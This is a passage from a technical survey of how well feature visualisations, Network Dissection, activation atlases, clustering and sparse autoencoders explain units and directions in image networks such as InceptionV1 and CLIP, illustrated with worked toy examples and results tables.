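Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, reasoned that people who understand a cause can predict what happens when it is removed. For each of 18 channels of InceptionV1, they took photographs that strongly activated the channel and made two copies of each. They covered a 90-by-90-pixel square, about a sixth of the image, where this lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the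 channel more.

Fifty online workers took part in each of five conditions:

| Reference images | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Optimised pictures | 67% |
| Photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66–67% |

People did better than chance without any references because some parts of a photograph are obviously more important than others. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is less covered is correct 63% of the time. People who saw optimised pictures scored only four points higher than this rule. The two researchers who designed the test did only slightly better than the online workers.

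This is evidence against the causal argument as a claim about what people learn. If optimised pictures isolated causes in a form people could use, they should have helped more than ordinary photographs. But the square was large enough to cover a dog's eyes and muzzle together, and according to the causal argument, the advantage of optimised pictures lies in separating such features. The experiment could therefore have missed a real benefit.

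A better test would use images that break the usual correlations, such as a dog's face without eyes, or the spoon that activated InceptionV1's fur unit. Optimised pictures may be most useful for suggesting hypotheses to test with such images, but none of the experiments with people measured how well the pictures do this.

### The peak and the ordinary range

Optimised pictures can activate a channel far more strongly than any photograph does. When Borowski and colleagues compared their reference images, the optimised pictures nearly always activated the channels about ten times as strongly as the photographs did. They also tried stopping the optimisation once the activation matched that of the photographs, but the resulting pictures had little contrast and hardly resembled meaningful features.

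A simple example shows why the peak can be misleading. As before, $D$ and $B$ are the evidence for a dog's face and for a ball, each between 0 and 3, but this time no photograph contains both. Three units compute

$$a_1 = D + 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(D+B-3), \qquad a_2 = B + 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(D+B-3), \qquad a_3 = 5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(D+B-3)$$

| Image | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | $a_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a dog ($D=3$, $B=0$) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
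| Photograph of a ball ($D=0$, $B=3$) | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Hybrid of both ($D=3$, $B=3$) | 15 | 15 | 15 |

All three units have the same optimised picture, a hybrid of a dog and a ball, and it activates them equally. On photographs, unit 1 detects dogs, unit 2 detects balls and unit 3 never responds. The picture correctly shows what activates each unit most, but using it to predict responses to photographs would give the wrong answer for all three.

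Gradient ascent can reach this hybrid. If the starting noise has slight traces of both objects, the ascent for unit 1 first strengthens the dog, since only $D$ has a gradient. Once $D$ is close to 3, the trace of a ball takes the sum above the threshold. Strengthening the ball then raises the activation four times as fast as strengthening the dog did before.

Real networks contain units like the third one. *Don't trust your eyes* reports that 156 channels of a 50-layer ResNet, or 0.69%, had zero activation on every image in the ImageNet training set. Optimisation still produced pictures for them that looked no different from those of active channels. InceptionV1 had no silent channels, so this problem doesn't affect its pictures.

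The silent channels are an extreme case of a more general limitation, which is that an optimised picture doesn't show what later layers do with a unit's output. The unit's role in the network depends partly on this. *Don't trust your eyes* cites a 1988 network that Lehky and Sejnowski built to judge the shape of shaded surfaces. Some of its units looked like edge detectors from their inputs, but their outgoing connections showed that they distinguished convex from concave surfaces.

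Anyone who controls a network can alter it so that its feature visualisations are misleading while its accuracy on photographs stays almost the same.

### How pictures and photographs differ along the layers

An optimised picture could strongly activate a unit by affecting the earlier layers much as a photograph does, or in a very different way. *Don't trust your eyes* compares the effects of pictures and photographs in an unaltered InceptionV1. The researchers used class units because each unit's label determines which photographs to compare with its picture. In each layer, they ranked the units by activation for an optimised picture, did the same for photographs, and measured how well the rankings agreed.

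They then rescaled the agreement $s$ using two baselines:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{s_{\text{picture, same class}} - s_{\text{photographs, different classes}}}{s_{\text{photographs, same class}} - s_{\text{photographs, different classes}}}$$

On this scale, an optimised picture of a crocodile scores 1 if it resembles photographs of crocodiles as much as they resemble one another, and 0 if it resembles them only as much as photographs of pizza do. Scores were roughly 0 through the first two thirds of InceptionV1's layers and rose only in the last third.

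The researchers conclude that networks process pictures and photographs largely along different paths. This casts doubt on whether the pictures predict a unit's behaviour, but the measurement doesn't quite establish separate paths. It gives every unit in a layer equal weight, including those responding to the river behind the crocodile or to the unnatural texture of the picture. The few units that matter most for recognising crocodiles could respond similarly to both images while most of the others differ. Comparing how much each earlier unit contributes to the class score would be more informative.

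The study didn't test pictures made for hidden units either. The same method would work for them if the photographs that most activate the unit replaced the photographs of a class. For a unit with several facets, such as one that responds to both dogs and cars, a low similarity would be ambiguous, because photographs of dogs and cars may already have a low similarity to each other.

### What a maximum can guarantee

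The same paper proves that one can conclude little from a visualisation without knowing more about the unit. It treats the unit as a function $f$ that assigns a value to every possible image. The viewer gets the images with the highest and lowest values, along with those two values. The visualisation counts as reliable if some method of interpreting it guarantees a good prediction of $f(x)$ for any new image $x$.

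A prediction halfway between the lowest and highest values is never wrong by more than half the range. The first theorem shows that no method can guarantee a smaller error if all one knows is that $f$ is a neural network, even one trained in the usual way to minimise its errors on a dataset. The same holds if all one knows is that $f$ is piecewise linear, as ReLU networks are. The second theorem shows that no method can even guarantee to tell whether $f(x)$ is closer to the highest value or to the lowest.

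An image with two pixels, each between 0 and 1, is enough to show why. Consider

$$f(x) = 0.9\,x_1 + 0.1\,x_2, \qquad g(x) = 0.1\,x_1 + 0.9\,x_2$$

Both functions have their highest value, 1, at $(1, 1)$ and their lowest, 0, at $(0, 0)$, so their visualisations are identical. But for the image $(1, 0)$, $f$ gives 0.9 and $g$ gives 0.1. If $x_1$ stands for a dog's face and $x_2$ for a ball, the blended picture shows that both raise the activation, but not how much each contributes.

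The guarantee fails here even though both functions are linear. It holds for constant functions and for linear functions of a single number. If a function is known to change only slowly from one image to another, one can also tell whether a value is closer to the function's maximum or minimum.

These theorems are compatible with the 82% that people scored with optimised pictures, because they concern the worst case over all functions of a given type and all possible images, including static. The 82% is an average from experiments that used photographs that activated trained units very strongly or very weakly. Units in trained networks may be far more regular than the theorems assume. The theorems rule out relying on the picture alone, but they consider only the single images that activate a unit most and least, whereas a researcher can look at several pictures, photographs and the weights.

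If simpler functions are easier to predict, more regular units should be easier for people to interpret. The researchers tested this on units of InceptionV1. They started the ascent from a strongly activating photograph and measured how much its direction changed from step to step. Units with smaller changes over the first two steps tended to have higher scores in an experiment with people (rank correlation −0.36). Over all 512 steps, the correlation was only −0.13 and not significant. The researchers call this very preliminary evidence.

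### Checking an explanation in words

Someone who has interpreted a picture can write a description, such as "dogs and cars", and test it on a large set of photographs. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, show that nearly all existing methods for scoring such descriptions compare the unit's activation on each image with how well that image fits the description. The methods differ mainly in how they make this comparison.

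The choice matters a great deal for units that respond to several things. Suppose a set of 10,000 photographs includes 100 of dogs and 100 of cars, and a unit responds strongly to exactly those 200. The table compares three descriptions:

| Description | Photographs that fit | Share of activating photographs that fit | Share of fitting photographs that activate | Overlap (IoU) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
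| Dogs | 100 | 50% | 100% | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Dogs or cars | 200 | 100% | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Pets or road vehicles | 400 | 100% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.99 |

IoU (intersection over union) is the number of photographs that both fit the description and activate the unit, divided by the number that do at least one. AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a random photograph that activates the unit fits the description better than a random one that doesn't, counting ties as half.

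People who look only at the photographs that activate the unit, as they do with the top nine, can't tell the correct description from the one that is too broad, and if they look only at the photographs that fit a description, they can't tell the correct one from the one that is too narrow. AUC barely penalises the broad description, because the 200 extra photographs it fits are few compared with the 9,600 that neither fit nor activate the unit.

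Oikarinen and colleagues turned these two kinds of error into sanity checks. One check deletes a random half of the labels for a correct description, which makes it too narrow. The other adds false labels, which makes it too broad. At a minimum, a good measure should give a clearly lower score in both cases. Only five of the 18 measures they examined passed: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1 score and the area under the precision–recall curve.

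Inspecting only the strongest activations failed, and so did AUC. The researchers consider the 2023 two-choice test closely related to AUC, which fits the finding that people can do well by elimination. A participant who believes that the dog-and-car unit detects pets and road vehicles in general would still nearly always choose correctly, because the other photograph seldom shows either.

The checks apply to descriptions, not directly to pictures. But if two people describe the same blended picture differently, a measure that passes both checks can show which description better matches the unit's responses to photographs.

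### Tests that ask where and what

Colin and colleagues designed their 2026 experiments to prevent participants from answering by elimination. In one, participants studied a feature and clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected it to be active. In the other, they described the feature in their own words. The study covered six vision transformers and analysed 13,400 responses from 377 people. The features were directions found by sparse autoencoders in each model's final representation, so the scores don't apply to single units.

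The click score accounts for how widely a feature is active. A click on a spot with average activation scores 50, and a click on the strongest spot scores 100. If the average activation is at the 70th percentile of the image's pixels, a click at the 85th percentile is halfway between the average and the top, so it scores 75.

| Model | Training | Click score | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence (1–5) |
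|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | ImageNet labels | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet labels | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images only | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images only | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Images with text | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Images with text | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

The four models trained without ImageNet labels all scored below ViT-B, which is about the same size. Models that did better on other visual tasks were neither easier nor harder to interpret. Features that were active in small, well-defined areas tended to be easier to understand.

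Participants saw nine photographs, nine heat maps and an optimised picture made with MACO, all together. No group saw the optimised picture alone, so the study can't show how much it contributed. People were most confident about DINOv2's features, but they located those features less accurately, and agreed less about what they were, than they did for any other model. This suggests caution about judging any picture by how clear it seems.

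## Explaining combinations of units instead of single units

Each layer of a network takes weighted sums of the units below it, so a layer can represent a feature as a combination of units even if no single unit responds only to that feature. Researchers call the list of weights, one per unit, a direction. If a visualisation blends classes only because it shows a single unit, a visualisation of the direction for one feature should blend them less.

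Suppose a layer has three units. Unit 1 responds to both cats and cars, as 4e:55 does. Unit 2 responds to fur, and unit 3 responds to shiny bodywork. The last two columns show the weighted sums for two directions.

| Photograph | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Weights (0.6, 0.8, 0) | Weights (0.6, 0.8, −0.45) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 3 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Car | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Cat and car | 6 | 4 | 4 | 6.8 | 5 |

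Unit 1 activates equally for a cat and a car. The direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) prefers cats, but its value is highest for the photograph with both, so gradient ascent would still tend to add a car. Giving the bodywork unit a weight of −0.45 cancels the car's contribution, so adding a car does not raise the value. A combination of units therefore removes the blend only if the weights are right, and the main difficulty is finding them.

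### Units and random directions

An early result suggested that single units have no special status. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) ranked held-out images by how strongly they activated single units, and then by how strongly they activated random directions in the same layer. In both a handwritten-digit network and AlexNet, the top images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as the top images for a unit. The researchers concluded that meaning lies in the layer's activity as a whole.

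The images were judged by eye and not scored. Some were also described as showing either of two features. One digit unit responded to a round stroke at the top or a straight stroke at the bottom, and one random direction responded to a straight stroke at the top or a round one at the bottom, so both the unit and the direction could be mixtures of features.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the judgement by eye with a score. Their method labels a convolutional unit in four steps:

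1. Collect images in which people have marked concepts, mostly pixel by pixel. The dataset, called Broden, covers 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours.
2. Run the images through the network and find the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions.
3. Enlarge the unit's grid of responses to the size of the image, and mark the areas above that level.
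4. Compute the overlap (IoU) between these areas and each concept. If the best overlap exceeds 0.04, the unit counts as a detector for that concept.

The score for a layer is its number of unique detectors, meaning the number of different concepts that at least one unit detects.

A unit can pass this test and still mix classes. Suppose cats cover 1% of the total image area, and the strongest 0.5% of a unit's responses fall half on cats and half on cars. The overlap with "cat" is 0.25 / (0.5 + 1 − 0.25) = 0.2, five times the threshold, so the unit counts as a cat detector. The method records only the best label, so it leaves out the cars. In a version of InceptionV1 trained on scenes, unit 4e:225 responded to both horses and dogs, and 4e:759 to both white ellipsoids and jets. Even if many units count as detectors, they may match other concepts too.

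### Rotating a layer

To compare units with other directions, Bau and colleagues took the 256 units of conv5 in an AlexNet trained on scenes and replaced them with 256 random directions at right angles to one another. This rotates the layer without losing information, because the opposite rotation restores the original activity exactly. The number of unique detectors fell by 80%, whereas it should have stayed about the same if most directions were as meaningful as units. With partial rotations, the number fell further the more they rotated the layer.

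In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) repeated the full rotation ten times on AlexNets trained on scenes and on ImageNet. The number of detectors fell in both, and fell more in the scene network, which had more to begin with. They also retrained the upper layers of a scene network with and without rotating the layer below. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.7% with the rotation and to 51.9% without it. The upper layers can evidently use a rotated layer almost as well, so accuracy alone doesn't explain why concepts line up with units. The ReLU on each unit is a more plausible explanation, since it had this effect in the toy networks.

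The same paper helps to explain why Szegedy and colleagues got a different result. For some concepts, such as heads, the image patches that most activated a rotated direction looked highly consistent, but across the whole dataset the direction overlapped with the concept less than the best single unit did. A few top images can make a direction look more selective than it is, just as an AlexNet unit's top images made it look like a monarch butterfly detector.

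Network Dissection is the better test because it covers the whole dataset, but it compares units only with random directions. A random direction in conv5 mixes 256 units with arbitrary weights, so it is unlikely to be cleaner than a single unit. The result leaves open whether carefully chosen directions are cleaner than units.

### How many units match a concept

Zhou and colleagues found the most unique detectors in the last convolutional layer of ResNet, followed by DenseNet, VGG, InceptionV1 and AlexNet. This ranking partly reflects size, since a layer with more units has more chances to match a concept. VGG had the most unique detectors relative to its number of units. When the researchers widened AlexNet's conv5 from 256 to 768 units and simplified the layers above it, many more unique detectors appeared, although accuracy hardly changed. Widening it further, to 1,024 and 2,048 units,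 added few new concepts.

People also checked the units of an AlexNet trained on scenes, using the patches that most activated each one:

| Layer | Units people could interpret | Colour or texture units | Object units | Automatic labels that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 55 | 2 | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 98 | 22 | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 108 | 109 | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 91 | 127 | 59% |
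| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 35 | 114 | 71% |

People could interpret 76% of the conv5 units, whereas in Gale and colleagues' naming test they agreed that the pictures showed a common object for only 4.3%. That test used optimised pictures and excluded shared colours and textures. The 76% figure comes from a test in which people saw patches of real photographs and only had to accept a phrase that described most of them, so a unit could count as interpretable even if a minority of its patches were unrelated.

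How well units line up with concepts also depends on training. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activity during training, left AlexNet's accuracy about the same (50.5% against 50.0%) but clearly reduced the number of concept detectors. Bau and colleagues suspect that the rescaling makes it easier for training to rotate a layer's representation. If so, visualising single units may work poorly in some networks even though their layers contain clear features.

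A later extension, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), acknowledges that the method relies on interpretable units emerging during training. Such units do emerge, and they can affect the network's accuracy. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) describes a unit for snow in the 16-layer VGG. Removing it lowered accuracy on ski resorts by 9–10%.

### Pictures of averaged activity

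One way to choose directions is to take them from the network's activity on real photographs. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) ran a million ImageNet photographs through InceptionV1 and, for each one, listed the activations of all the units in a layer at one random position. They used UMAP, a method similar to t-SNE, to place the lists on a plane with similar ones close together. They then divided the plane into a grid, averaged the lists in each cell, and made an optimised picture for each average.

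They didn't simply maximise the weighted sum. If $v$ is the averaged list and $h$ is the layer's activity at one position of the new image, the objective is

$$\frac{(h \cdot v)^{n+1}}{(\lVert h \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert)^{n}}$$

This equals the weighted sum $h \cdot v$ times their cosine similarity raised to the power $n$. An image therefore scores higher when it activates the units both strongly and in the right proportions. For the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) in the earlier example, the cat alone gives a weighted sum of 5, and the cat with the car gives 6.8. With $n = 2$, the cat alone still scores 5 because its proportions match exactly, but the cat with the car scores only 4.6. The objective can remove a blend that plain maximisation would produce.

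In layer 4c, the atlas has a region of animal heads, but the pictures show eyes, fur and noses of generic mammals rather than separate kinds of animal. Other regions show legs on different types of ground, water, text, people and round fruit. By layer 5b, the pictures correspond more closely to the labelled classes. Some concepts also combine between these layers. Sand and water have separate pictures in 4c, and both contribute to the class "sandbar", while in 5b a single picture contains both.

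These pictures suggest that the middle layers share features among animals even across whole patterns of activity. A mixture of mammals in a picture from layer 4c is therefore not just a side effect of looking at single units.

Pictures of combinations can still blend less related things too. One picture in the atlas for 5b combines the red stitching of a baseball with a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. Carter and colleagues tested this link by pasting a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, which changed the network's classification to "great white shark". They found a similar link between the air tanks of scuba divers and steam locomotives. Across ten patches of this kind, each pasted into 1,000 photographs, the classification changed to the intended class in about two cases out of five. They hand-picked the patches, so this rate doesn't measure how common such links are, but the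 results do show that some mixtures in these pictures reflect what the network uses.

Averaging can also create a blend. If a grid cell contained one cat with the activity (3, 4, 0) and one car with (3, 0, 4), the average would be (3, 2, 2), which matches neither. UMAP should keep such different activity patterns apart, but it reduces hundreds of dimensions to two, and the result depends on its settings and on the size of the grid cells. An atlas also shows only whole patterns, so it can't show that a pattern consists of, say, a fur feature and a grass feature that each occur in other combinations.

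### Clustering to split units and find directions

PURE, the method of Dreyer and colleagues, takes a single unit and groups the images that activate it most by how the preceding layer contributed to the unit's activation on each image. The paper assigns each group to a separate "virtual" unit. PURE then assigns a new image to the virtual unit whose average contributions are most similar to that image's.

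Grouping images by contributions ignores activity that doesn't affect the unit, unlike the older approach of grouping them by all the activity in a layer. Consider a unit that detects vegetation on the horizon, and two photographs with such vegetation, one also showing an aeroplane and the other a boat. If the activity for vegetation, aeroplanes and boats is (3, 4, 0) in one photograph and (3, 0, 4) in the other, the cosine similarity is only 0.36, and the two could end up in different groups. If only vegetation contributes to the unit, the contributions are (3, 0, 0) for both photographs, so they stay together. Dreyer and colleagues saw activity-based grouping cause this problem for a real unit of this kind. By CLIP's measure, their contribution-based groups in a 101-layer ResNet were visually more distinct than groups based on activity, and nearly as distinct as those from DINOv2, which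 sorts the image patches directly by appearance.

PURE can separate only the images that already activate the chosen unit. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues searched a whole layer instead. They recorded the activity of 256 units in an early layer of a 50-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, clustered the images with k-means, and used the centre of each cluster as a direction. They scored each direction by using another network to measure the similarity between its five most activating images.

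The cluster directions scored higher than single units and directions from several other methods, including a sparse autoencoder. Varying the number of clusters from 128 to 512 made little difference. Even adding two units together sometimes gave a clearer result than either unit alone, although most pairs were worse. The units that were clearest alone gained least from pairing.

This result partly answers the question Network Dissection left open, since well-chosen directions did beat single units. However, k-means builds each direction from images with similar activity, so the top images for that direction should look similar. Clusters beat units even in untrained networks, so part of their advantage must come from the images and the clustering method. The layer was also too early in the network to provide much evidence about blends of object classes.

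### Rewriting a layer with a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder has no need to assign each image to one cluster, since it can combine several dictionary entries. In the simplest version, described by Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, an encoder computes from the layer's activity $v$ how active each entry is, and a decoder adds the entries back together:

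$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\top}(v - b)\big), \qquad \hat v = W_{\text{dec}}^{\top} f + b$$

Training minimises the loss

$$\lVert v - \hat v \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared difference between the original activity and the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the entries' activations, multiplied by $\lambda$, which sets how strongly training favours using few entries. Each row of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one entry, and $b$ is a learned offset.

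For the layer with the cat-and-car unit, a dictionary could contain these two entries, with $b = 0$:

$$d_{\text{cat}} = (0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0), \qquad d_{\text{car}} = (0.6,\ 0,\ 0.8)$$

The cat photograph's activity, (3, 4, 0), is 5 times the cat entry. The car photograph's activity, (3, 0, 4), is 5 times the car entry, and the activity for the photograph with both is the sum of the two. Unit 1's activity is therefore the sum of two parts, $0.6 f_{\text{cat}} + 0.6 f_{\text{car}}$. The encoder weights for the cat entry can be the (0.6, 0.8, −0.45) from the first table, which respond to the cat and ignore the car. Adding a car to a picture then does not increase the encoder's output for "cat", so maximising that output does not favour pictures with cars. Maximising the weighted sum with the decoder entry $d_{\text{cat}}$ does, because that entry still gives weight to unit 1, which the car also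 activates.

Training would find these entries because they lower the loss. With $\lambda = 0.2$, reconstructing the cat exactly from the cat entry gives a loss of 0.2 × 5 = 1. A dictionary whose entries were the three original units would need activations of 3 and 4 for the same photograph, giving a loss of 1.4. The penalty is also one source of error. Lowering the cat entry's activation to 4.9 adds 0.01 to the squared difference but takes 0.02 off the penalty, so the autoencoder slightly underestimates the cat.

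### The early layers of InceptionV1

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the first five layers of InceptionV1, up to block 3b. Their dictionaries had two to eight times as many entries as the activations they reconstructed had dimensions. To avoid relying only on the images that activated each entry most, Gorton examined photographs from ten levels of activation, along with optimised images.

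Several units are sums of simpler parts. A unit in 3b that responds to boundaries with fur on one side split into an entry for boundaries in general and another for fur boundaries of the same orientation. Other entries detect curves at orientations for which the network has no single curve unit.

The closest parallel to a blended picture is a unit in 3b that responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it into three main entries, one for each orientation and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the double-curve entry was a failure of the autoencoder, and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger sparsity penalty. In these, the double-curve entry became weaker and the single-curve entries became stronger.

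This result fits the view that the unit combines two features, but it also shows that the dictionary depends on a setting the researcher chooses. The paper presents examples, not a systematic comparison. Its results are about curves and textures in block 3b, before recognisable parts of objects appear, and don't show whether cats separate from cars in 4e.

### Measured gains over single units

The most direct comparison for images is the 2026 test described earlier, in which 74% of dictionary features passed as showing a clear shared concept, compared with 28% of single units.

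Pach and colleagues used photographs to compare units and dictionary entries in CLIP's image transformer. They scored each unit or entry by the average similarity between pairs of images, weighted by how strongly both images activate it. In the last layer they studied, the best original unit scored 0.01. The best entry in a dictionary of the same size scored 0.57 with one type of autoencoder and 0.82 with another. About 90% of the entries in the second dictionary scored higher than the original units. The improvement therefore doesn't depend on having more entries than units. When people saw the top 16 images for each of two units or entries and chose the more uniform set, their choice matched the scores in 79% of cases, rising to 93.5% when the scores were far apart.

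The gap, from 0.01 to 0.57 or more, exaggerates the difference one would see in a picture. Units in this part of CLIP can be negative, and the score rescales each unit's range to between 0 and 1, so an image with no particular effect on a unit can end up near 0.5. Suppose ten out of 1,000 photographs show the same breed of cat and have a rescaled activation of 1, while the rest are at 0.5. The pairs of cats then make up less than 0.1% of the total weight, so the unit's score is close to the average for unrelated photographs, even though all its top images show the same breed. A dictionary entry that is zero for the other 990 photographs would be scored on the cats alone. Entries therefore score higher for being zero on most images, as well as for being specific when active.

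Pach and colleagues also changed the entries' activations and observed the effect on LLaVA, a language model that uses CLIP to process images. When they set the knife entry to a negative value, LLaVA stopped mentioning the knives in a photograph but still described the strawberries and the cutting board. This is stronger evidence than similarity among the images that most activate an entry, because it shows that later processing can treat the knife separately from its surroundings.

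Dictionary entries aren't automatically easy for people to understand, as Colin and colleagues' uneven click scores showed. They also measured how well people's descriptions matched an entry's top images. The models scored between 0.253 and 0.274, compared with an average of 0.19 for mismatched pairs. The study left out entries active in more than 10% of image patches, so it provides little evidence about the broadest ones.

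### What depends on the dictionary

In Pach and colleagues' experiments, enlarging the dictionary increased the number of specific entries but also the number of poor ones. The best entry became more specific as the dictionary grew, reaching a score of 1.00 at 64 times the layer's width, though an entry that responds to only a few nearly identical photographs could also get that score. Across all entries, scores rose until the dictionary was four times as wide as the layer and then fell, and the largest dictionaries scored lower than the one with the same width as the layer.

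Using fewer entries at a time also makes them more specific, but it makes the reconstruction less accurate. With one active entry per image, the reconstruction accounted for 31.3% of the variation in the layer's activity. With 20 entries, the standard setting, it accounted for 66.8%, and with 50 it accounted for 74.9%. The standard setting therefore misses about a third of the variation. Some of this may be noise, but some may be features that the network uses, so a set of clean pictures can leave out part of what the layer represents.

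*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* raises a more basic objection to directions. A direction is supposed to represent the same feature whether it is weak or strong, but in a network with ReLUs its effect can change with its strength. For example, if a later unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(s - 2)$ from the strength $s$ of a cat direction, it outputs 0 at strength 1, 1 at strength 3 and 4 at strength 6. A weak cat signal has no effect on this unit, while doubling the signal from 3 to 6 quadruples the unit's output. An optimised picture shows the direction at its strongest, so it doesn't reveal these differences.

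### Cats and cars, or two breeds of dog

A method that separates cats from cars is probably separating unrelated features, but when it separates two breeds of dog, it may be splitting a single feature that the network uses for both.

In the earlier example of a muzzle unit $D$ and a curly-coat unit $C$, a poodle has the activity (3, 2) and a Labrador (3, 0), so the network uses the muzzle unit for both breeds. A dictionary that reflected this would have one entry for muzzles, (1, 0), and one for curls, (0, 1). The poodle would then need activations of 3 and 2, which add up to 5. With a separate poodle entry, (0.83, 0.55), the same photograph needs only one activation of 3.6, so the sparsity penalty favours the poodle entry. The muzzle entry would then be active for Labradors but not for poodles, although poodles have muzzles too. Someone looking at its top images would call it a Labrador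 detector.

Pictures of these two entries might each show a single breed, one a poodle and the other a Labrador. They would look better than a muzzle unit's mixture of breeds, but they would hide that the network detects muzzles the same way in both breeds. Researchers can't detect this mistake from the similarity score or the clarity of the pictures, because both improve when a shared feature splits.

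Comparing contributions from the preceding layer, as Hesse and colleagues did for clocks and cauliflowers, provides better evidence. If two breeds activate a unit through the same muzzle and fur inputs, listing the breeds separately describes the photographs more than the unit. Another useful test is to show the network a dog of a breed absent from its training data. The dog should activate a shared muzzle feature about as strongly as a poodle does, but activate separate poodle and Labrador detectors only to the extent that it resembles either breed.
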